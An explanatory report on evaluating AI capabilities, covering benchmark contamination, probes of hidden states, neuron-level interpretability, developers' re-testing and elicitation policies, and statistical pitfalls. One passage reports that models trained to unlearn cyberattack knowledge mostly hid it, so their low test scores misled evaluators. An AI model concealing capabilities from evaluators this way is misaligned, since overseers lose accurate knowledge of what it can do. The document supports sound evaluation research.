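A model can score well by remembering answers. SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs on which scores doubled in a year, uses public code that AI developers may include in training data. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has seen a bug before may fix it but fail on a new one of the same difficulty, so its score overstates its ability.

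OpenAI also found that many of the benchmark's automatic checks rejected correct repairs, which made scores too low. The two errors do not simply cancel out, because a model that has memorised the official repair will pass even a badly written check, while a model that produces an equally good repair of its own may fail. Adding a fixed number of points to every score therefore cannot correct for bad checks.

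Requiring a model to be more reliable also lowers its estimated time horizon. METR usually calculates the horizon for a 50% success rate, but it also calculates one for 80%. At 80%, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to little more than one.

The gap is so wide partly because the curve METR fitted to this model is shallow. With other reasonable curves, the usual horizons of recent models fall by up to 35% and the stricter ones rise by up to 100%, so the gap narrows but remains.

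Pass@*k* gives a model credit for one success among many attempts, while the 80% horizon covers only tasks the model usually completes. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, but a business that wants to stop checking the answers needs nearly all of them to be right.

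## Measuring capabilities from a model's internal activity

All of those re-tests scored what a model wrote. An evaluator who has the weights can also record what happens inside the model, which is the closest thing AI testing has to a CT scan of a fragment. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Software can save all of these numbers exactly, but someone still has to work out what they mean. Like other records of AI tests, the recording covers only the prompts that the evaluator ran.

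### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's hidden state. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether a model represents what kind of help a request needs. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or reasoning, and whether it involves changing something in the world, such as booking a flight. These three yes-or-no labels give eight classes. The paper calls them "capability requirements", a term that describes what the request needs, not what the model can do.

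They started with 1,600 labelled requests, 200 in each class. They ran each one through the model and saved the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would begin its answer. Then they fitted a separate probe for each question at each layer. The probe multiplies every number in the hidden state by a weight of its own, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

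probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*))

Fitting adjusts the weights *w* until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, with a penalty on large weights. A probe with 4,096 weights and 1,600 examples can match almost any labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training requests means little. Choo and colleagues therefore used 160 other requests to choose the best layer for each question and another 920 for the final test, including 400 from subject areas they had reserved for testing.

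They also gave each model the definitions and four labelled examples, then asked it to classify the 920 requests in words. An answer counted as correct only if all three labels were right.

| Model | Probes, ordinary requests | Model's own answers, ordinary requests | Probes, misleading requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 69.5% | 60.9% |
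| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 54.4% | 58.2% |

With Llama, the probes were right and the model's answer was wrong on 29.6% of the requests, while the opposite happened on only 3.6%. Much of the gap between the probes and the models' answers probably comes from the number of examples, since the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled examples and the models had seen four. Choo and colleagues also trained a classifier on 1,600 labelled examples that only counts words and word pairs in the request. It scored 83.3%, at least 13 points above every model's own answers. Some of the labelling rules are also rather artificial. A request to find a hotel counts as changing nothing, even if the user obviously means to book one, because only the verb matters. The probes' lead over the best text-only classifier, about 7 to 9 points, is better evidence that the hidden states contain something useful.

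The misleading requests were 220 questions whose wording suggests a wrong label. One is a request for the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests that the answer needs live data, but the request already contains the number. On these requests, the probes' scores fell to between 58% and 62%, and the text-only classifiers' scores to between 36% and 39%. The probes had evidently relied on wording too, though less heavily. The scores for the models' own answers are for the ordinary requests, so it is unclear whether the gap between those scores and the probes' would remain with misleading wording.

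### Facts that a model never states

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made a fairer comparison by measuring knowledge the same way inside and outside the model. They took a question, collected possible answers to it, and checked how well different methods ranked them:

*K* = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

An external method can use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, while an internal method can also use hidden states. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a higher average *K* than every external one, by more than chance would explain.

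One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses that shares its number with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put only three pairs in the right order, because the model strongly favoured "BMW". Asking the model whether each answer was true put five pairs in the right order, and a probe put all eight in the right order. The probe gave its top answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability of only 0.465, so it rated every candidate more likely wrong than right, but this doesn't affect *K*, which measures only the order.

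The full test covered about 1,700 questions on four subjects: spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or Gemma 2 9B, and another language model marked them. If the correct answer from their dataset never appeared, they added it. The probe outperformed all three external methods they tried, for every model and subject. On average, its *K* was 40% higher than the best external method's (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

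For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share falls to 7.2% if the model must also have given that answer a probability below 1%. Most testers would conclude after 1,000 failures that the model did not know the fact.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have memorised these facts. It also had not simply learned to prefer answers to which the model assigns high probability, or it would have ranked the missing answers near the bottom. But it could have gained an advantage just by recognising real names, because the correct answer is always a real name and some of the model's wrong answers may be invented. The definition also requires the probe to beat every external method, and they tested only three. Asking the model whether an answer was true worked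 best of the three in every case, which explains why Llama's gap was so small. A better way of asking might expose more of the knowledge without a probe.

### Controls for what the probe learned

A probe may also learn to do the task itself instead of reading the result from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a check for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and used that label wherever the word occurred. Nothing in ELMo could correspond to these random labels, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which word had which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control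 task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One extra layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One extra layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes label parts of speech equally well, but the one with 1,000 extra units is almost as good at predicting nonsense labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control also changed how two of ELMo's layers compared. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% compared with 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do slightly better on the first layer because they can identify individual words more easily there.

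*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in the control task. The best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike any natural language task. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still takes high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property. That goes too far, since random labels can expose memorisation but not a shortcut in the real labels. If every request to book something were about travel, a probe meant to detect booking requests could detect the topic instead and still be highly selective.

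Researchers can design a control for a shortcut they already suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Copying states from early in the reasoning succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This rules out position as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts that nobody thought of.

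### Changing the activity

A model may also contain information that it never uses. Researchers can test whether it uses the information by altering its hidden states while it runs and seeing how its answers change. Nobody can test the gear in Fragment D this way, because the mechanism's wheels are corroded. Hugging Face's *J-Space* lists requirements for claiming to have found a concept inside a model, including evidence from altering hidden states and evidence that the model uses the same representation in different contexts.

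The simplest test is to remove the information. If the model then fails, and removing a random pattern of the same size does no harm, it was probably using that information. If it still succeeds, it may have a second copy elsewhere. The results of adding information are harder to interpret. If a researcher copies in a hidden state that contains the solution, the test shows only that the model can put the solution into words, not that it could have worked it out. The same problem arises when a scaffold supplies part of a solution.

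Choo and colleagues did not alter the hidden states, and they acknowledge that their results do not show whether a model uses the information when it chooses a tool. Gekhman and colleagues tried to use the hidden knowledge by letting the probe choose among each model's 1,000 answers. This raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and would have raised it to 32.0% if those answers had always included the correct one. Because the probe chose the answers, the improvement reflects the combined performance of the model and the probe.

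### A new reading of single neurons

A probe combines thousands of numbers, whereas a neuron, a single unit inside a layer, calculates just one. That number sets how strongly the neuron adds a fixed pattern to the hidden state. For years most researchers thought neurons were the wrong place to look. Anthropic (2023) described many of them as responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example, a neuron in the image model Inception v1, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones.

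In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped develop the earlier view at OpenAI. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He makes a similar correction to the original example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Nothing later in the network reads that combination back out, so he no longer thinks the car feature was hidden there.

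Cammarata also estimates how common clear neurons are in the language model Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

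The rise from 1.7% to 90% cannot be due to a new analysis alone, because the model, the tools and the method of counting all changed. The network also changed in the case of Inception v1's last layer, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. One researcher reports that 99 to 100% of them are now easy to interpret, but only after he improved the network's design and retrained it. The cat-and-car neuron is more like the misread eclipse glyph, because the object stayed the same and only the interpretation changed.

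The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata treats such growth as ordinary generalisation, but a stricter judge might count two jobs. He acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold and on how much weak activity the researcher includes.

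*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, looks at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires when a text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it is about the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", a name missing from the automatic description of what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

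In Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Another model used each description to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The test was to distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text, which is easier than distinguishing them from passages on a similar subject.

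A test on more models makes the first result look less general. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still far above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept in their model. The number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore need a smaller share of its neurons for each token and still leave a researcher with many more to understand.

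Understanding what a neuron does is not enough to measure a capability, which usually depends on many neurons. These studies come closest in a test of "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous material. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), examined public models that had been trained to unlearn knowledge useful in cyberattacks. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model to see how the training had lowered the scores and whether the facts remained. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so an evaluator who relied on those models' low scores would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. Looking inside was useful here partly because Shone and Dunlap knew what the models had once contained, but an evaluator of an ordinary model has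 no earlier version known to have the capability.

### When a probe finds nothing

Measuring a model's internal activity cannot yet establish that the model lacks a capability. Suppose a hidden state stores two facts, each as 0 or 1, and a task depends on whether they differ. The right answer is "same" for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and "different" for (0, 1) and (1, 0). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, even though the hidden state contains everything the task requires. The probe can therefore miss a capability the model has. A probe with an extra layer can get all four right, but only by comparing the facts itself, which the model may be unable to do.

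Mahran extends the theorem on evaluator resolution to probes. If a probe cannot tell two hidden states apart, that does not prove that the model treats them alike. The probes described here also needed labelled examples, so someone had to suspect that the model had the capability and know the right answers in advance.

Arguing that a model lacks a capability, without relying on particular probes, would require understanding most of the network. In response to Cammarata's essay, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understood less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Both objections came before the November measurements, but none of those measurements comes close to fully explaining a leading model.

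Many capabilities that matter for a release decision are also long procedures. In an attack like AISI's 32-step one, each step depends on what the earlier ones uncovered, so no single hidden state contains the whole attack. A probe might show that the model recognises a certain weakness in a server, but evaluators still have to run the model to find out whether it can complete the attack. Outside evaluators often cannot use probes, because probing requires access to the weights, which the companies with the strongest models keep private. All the probing results above come from open models with fewer than ten billion weights.

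## How evaluations are recorded, repeated and paid for

To repeat a test of an AI model, an evaluator needs to know which model the original testers used and how they set it up. Researchers often leave this out of their papers. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers on tests of language models and looked for these details in every full text they could get. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. Among the full texts on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% made clear whether that mode was on.

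### Old models and missing settings

The auditors searched OpenAlex, a free index of academic work, for terms such as "large language model" and "ChatGPT" in papers from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 112,303 records. They then used a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to pick out, from titles and abstracts, the papers in which researchers had tested a named model on a practical task. They hand-coded a sample to check the results. They could get a usable full text for only about a quarter of the chosen papers, and estimate that their search caught about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas they checked.

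To measure how outdated the tested models were, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI sets GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores mean anything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 142.0, for example, and the later and larger Claude Opus 4.5 has 149.9. For each paper, the auditors calculated

gap = score of the best public model on the test date − score of the best model in the paper

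The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between those two Claude models, and it grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of this gap is much less certain than its existence, because it depends on the test date, which most papers omit. For those papers, the auditors assumed that the test was run 180 days before publication. The median rose to 14.84 if they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 if they assumed a year. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median was 3.52. That figure could be too low for the rest, because researchers who record the date may also be more careful to test a recent model. Many papers also named only "ChatGPT", which the auditors took to mean GPT-3.5, an old model. When they instead guessed the version from the date, the median fell to 9.01.

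Gringras and Salahshoor did not re-run any of the tests, and they warn that a result about an old model can still be correct. It can mislead readers who apply it to newer models, which the papers often encourage. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general. They found no clear difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions in how far the tested models were behind the best ones (−0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20), so the audit does not support the idea that outdated models explain the negative conclusions.

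Settings missing from the record are a bigger problem for a re-test than the age of the models. An evaluator can learn from testing an old model again, but only by changing one thing at a time. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, raising the reasoning effort from medium to high added about 16 points to GPT-6 Astra's score. If one team reported the lower score without the effort level and another later reported the higher one, readers could easily mistake the change of setting for a newly discovered capability.

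The prompting strategy was described in 71.9% of the full texts, but only 5.6% of those on models that could use tools made clear whether the model had access to them. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) reported every setting that applied. That share was 0.6% in 2023 and 3% in 2026.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist. Its three core items are the exact model version, the kind of system the conclusion covers, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences, so lack of space is a poor reason to omit them. Including them would prevent much of the confusion about which model a claim concerns, but a true re-test would also need the prompt, tools, budget and grader.

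### When companies have to test again

Developers' own safety policies largely determine when the strongest models must be retested. These policies began as voluntary promises, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they have since served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had an unusually clear rule for re-testing a model whose weights had not changed. It required Anthropic to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, including better prompts and scaffolds. The second trigger applied to existing models as well as new ones. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no more precise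 way to measure their effect.

The policy also set a demanding standard for elicitation. Anthropic had to test versions without the safety training that makes a model refuse, and consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts. It also had to leave a margin for improvements in the months after the test. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a dangerous level, it had to act as if the model had reached that level.

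An earlier version of the policy required Anthropic to test every three months, devote 1% of compute to elicitation, and keep a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model and the danger level. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the other two requirements, explaining that specific methods can become outdated and that the science was not mature enough to set a precise buffer. That objection is fair, but a sixfold buffer was probably too small anyway. Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey found that most elicitation techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, so one new technique could have used up nearly all of that buffer.

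Anthropic's (2026) history of the document lists where the company fell short of that first policy. It finished one set of evaluations three days late, and in one area it did not design the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or generating several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. But step-by-step prompting had been well known since 2022, and its absence from some of a leading developer's safety tests shows that under-elicitation is a practical problem.

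Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public and some it uses only internally. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

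Anthropic's newer policy is stricter in some ways. The reports are public, and outside experts must review any report that covers a model able to automate AI research and has important redactions. But Anthropic has dropped the rule about six months of better elicitation and the list of techniques. It promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, and each report must include evaluation results for every model it covers, but Anthropic does not have to run those evaluations again. If someone invents a much better scaffold for a model already on sale, Anthropic does not have to analyse it before the next report.

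OpenAI has also moved away from fixed intervals. In the 2023 version of its policy, quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, it promised to evaluate its leading models at every doubling of effective compute during training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead lists the events that trigger testing. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release and any AI agent that substantially extends what such systems can do. It tests a model again when it changes access enough to make the earlier assessment unreliable, for example by releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model.

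OpenAI's elicitation standard is at least as specific as Anthropic's old one. Evaluators should use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators should also fine-tune the model, since attackers could do the same. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". It therefore accepts the argument for re-testing, but it decides when to re-test.

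OpenAI relies mainly on automated evaluations to make frequent testing affordable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company also plans less frequent but more rigorous "deep dives", which include work with human experts and laboratory studies.

New evidence can change an assessment quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, describes internal test results from the previous few days on a forthcoming model called Astra. The night before publication, the company had concluded that it could no longer rule out Astra having "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its framework. Astra's weights may still have been changing, so this is weak evidence about latent capability. It does show a company acting on a danger it could not rule out, without waiting for proof.

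Google DeepMind has loosened its timetable too. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, it aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 version calls for a new risk assessment when an updated model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Google DeepMind relies on alert thresholds for a safety margin, since a model should reach them before it reaches the dangerous level.

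### What the law adds

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company applies both.

Under the Code, OpenAI must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Further training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident could provide such grounds. So could access to new tools or a larger computing budget, either of which can reveal a latent capability even if the model's weights haven't changed. Between full assessments, OpenAI may run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects that the risks have changed.

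OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The first exemption is a problem for latent capabilities, which only a re-test could reveal. A developer may believe that nothing has changed just because nobody has tried a better method.

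The Code is stricter about elicitation than about timing. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods and at least match what the relevant attackers could do. They must also add a safety margin for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test, though the Code lets them choose the size of the margin. OpenAI applies such a margin by sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out.

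SB 53 mainly requires model builders to disclose their risk management protocols (CIO Dive). Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law does not prescribe an elicitation method or a safety margin, so it mostly holds companies to rules they have written themselves.

| Policy or law | When a new assessment is due | Elicitation | Safety margin |
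|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of better methods | What a realistic attacker could do, without safety training | Headroom for later improvements |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Report every 3 to 6 months, and for much more capable or riskier models | "Significant effort", no listed techniques | No set figure |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New frontier model, major change in access, or unexpected jump in capability | Highest settings, few refusals, best scaffolds | Results count as a lower bound |
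| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Scaffolds and other aids | Alert thresholds |
| EU Code, July 2025 | New evidence, tools or computing budget; six-monthly update with exemptions | State of the art, at least matching attackers | Required, size not set |
| SB 53, January 2026 | New or substantially modified model | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |

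The main change in 2025 and 2026 was that companies replaced numerical rules for re-testing with judgment. That makes it easier for companies to adopt new methods, but harder for outsiders to show that a company has missed a re-test. Anyone could see that Anthropic was three days late when the interval was three months, but it would be much harder to prove that OpenAI should have reassessed a model sooner under an "as needed" rule.

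### What has to be kept

A re-test requires the model's weights, which are cheap to store. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which costs roughly $50 a month at common cloud-storage prices. Protecting the weights from thieves, who could use the model for harm, costs much more. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that guarding weights against most non-state attackers would require 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security, although this work also protects the models in use.

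In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was that retiring models restricts research on them. Under the safety policy in force at the time, however, Anthropic would delete the weights of a dangerous model if it could not secure the model even with interim measures. It expected this to happen rarely, if ever, and the rewritten policy has no such provision.

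Anthropic can keep a model's weights without giving anyone else access to them, and it can still withdraw the model from customers. It explained that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to how many there are. An outside evaluator therefore needs the company's help to re-test a withdrawn model, and the promise to keep the weights would end if the company ceased to exist.

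In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was ending access to Codex, its code-writing model, which about a hundred academic papers had relied on. After complaints, it kept Codex available through a programme for researchers. Researchers can avoid this problem by using open models, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them.

Evaluators also need complete transcripts, including the model's answers, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Bigio and Sanders found the fault in the ARC-AGI-3 software by reading the records of GPT-5.6 Sol's games. The final scores alone would have shown only that the model did badly. If a company hides a model's reasoning from outside testers, the testers' transcripts will lack some of the most useful evidence.

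The tasks need version numbers because evaluators often correct or replace them. METR could separate the effect of its new software from that of its new tasks because it still had the old tasks and could run both sets. A saved task for an agent has to include its files, its software and a copy of any website it uses, since the live site may have changed by the next test.

Grader code matters for the same reason. Suppose a grader accepts 60 of 100 answers, and a corrected version accepts 70 of the same answers. If a re-test with the corrected grader gives 75, only 5 of the 15 extra points can come from the new run. An evaluator who has lost the old answers or the old grader cannot separate the effect of the correction from that of the new run. If another language model does the grading, evaluators need to keep its exact version too, since the company that runs it may change or withdraw it.

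### The cost in money and staff

Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests because testing every three months had forced its teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. This is a serious objection to routine re-testing. If a team with fixed resources tests twice as often, it has half as much time for each round, and rushed elicitation is more likely to miss a capability. Extra rounds could therefore produce more results but reveal less about what a model can do.

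Thorough evaluation is slow even for small models. Taylor and colleagues' second team spent 240 person-hours on five models and still misjudged most of them. The EU Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 working days for most risks. Running the strongest models is also expensive. One of GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000.

The cost of testing affects academic researchers most. Gringras and Salahshoor worry that independent groups will be left with old, cheap models while a few well-funded laboratories test the best ones, though they did not measure how much cost affects the choice of model. They recommend that research funders pay for access. For their own audit, they had planned to use an OpenAI model to read the papers but switched to the DeepSeek model, partly because it cost about 7% as much per token. This was a reasonable way to save money, since they disclosed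 the change and compared the DeepSeek model's answers with those of other models.

Companies try to limit the expense by running cheap tests often and thorough ones only when the cheap ones give cause for concern. A capability is then found only if both tests detect it. If the cheap test flags 60% of the models that have a dangerous capability, and the thorough test confirms 90% of those, the combination finds only 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. Under-elicitation is also most likely in the cheap test. A trigger for re-testing works better when it comes from outside the test, such as a new scaffold that has raised scores on similar models, because the evaluator can then decide to re-test without having already detected the capability.

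### Leaked questions and lucky results

Each use of a test can expose its questions. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a 2024 audit by Balloccu and colleagues, which found that researchers using ChatGPT had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to its models within a year. A company that trains on such conversations may teach its next model the answers.

If a model's weights are the same, it cannot have learned anything from earlier rounds, so leaked answers distort a re-test only if the model now has a tool, such as web search, that can find them. Leaks do distort comparisons with newer models.

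Private tasks reduce the risk, which is why ARC Prize keeps some of its games private. But evaluators who test a closed model have to send the tasks to the company's computers, so they need an agreement that the company will not store them or use them for training. Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to check. A faulty task can go unnoticed for years if only the people who wrote it have seen it, so evaluators could publish a batch after they finish using it and replace it with a new one.

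Trying many setups can also make a model appear to have a capability it lacks. If each of 20 independent setups has a 5% chance of giving this false result, the chance of getting at least one is about 64%.

The best score is misleading for the same reason. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts and the model guesses afresh each time, the best score will be about 33 on average. On 100 new questions, that prompt will score about 25.

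One remedy is to demand stronger evidence when making more comparisons. With 20 setups, limiting the chance of a false positive to 0.25% for each result keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. Gringras and Salahshoor used a similar correction for their three main hypotheses, which they had registered in advance along with the results that would count against them. Because the list was public, they could not quietly drop the hypothesis about negative papers when it failed.

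But stricter thresholds also make a real but rare capability easier to miss. Evaluators can search for such capabilities as widely as they like, provided they then choose the most promising setup and a passing score before testing on fresh tasks. Even this may be unnecessary when a success could hardly be luck. If a model breaks into a well-defended network once in 200 attempts, and the evaluators confirm the break-in, the 199 failures do not make it a statistical accident.

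### Delay

Thorough testing can delay a release, and a competitor may not wait. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and decide what to do within about a month of the trigger. It once missed its deadline by three days, which gave its teams time to improve their elicitation, so a short delay can be worthwhile. A long delay may be harder to justify if the model is less capable than others already on sale.

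A company can re-test a model while customers continue to use it, so re-tests need not delay anything, but the results may come too late to prevent some of the harm. If the company still controls access, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model. It cannot recall weights it has published, so a company that plans to publish them has more reason to take the extra time to re-test first.
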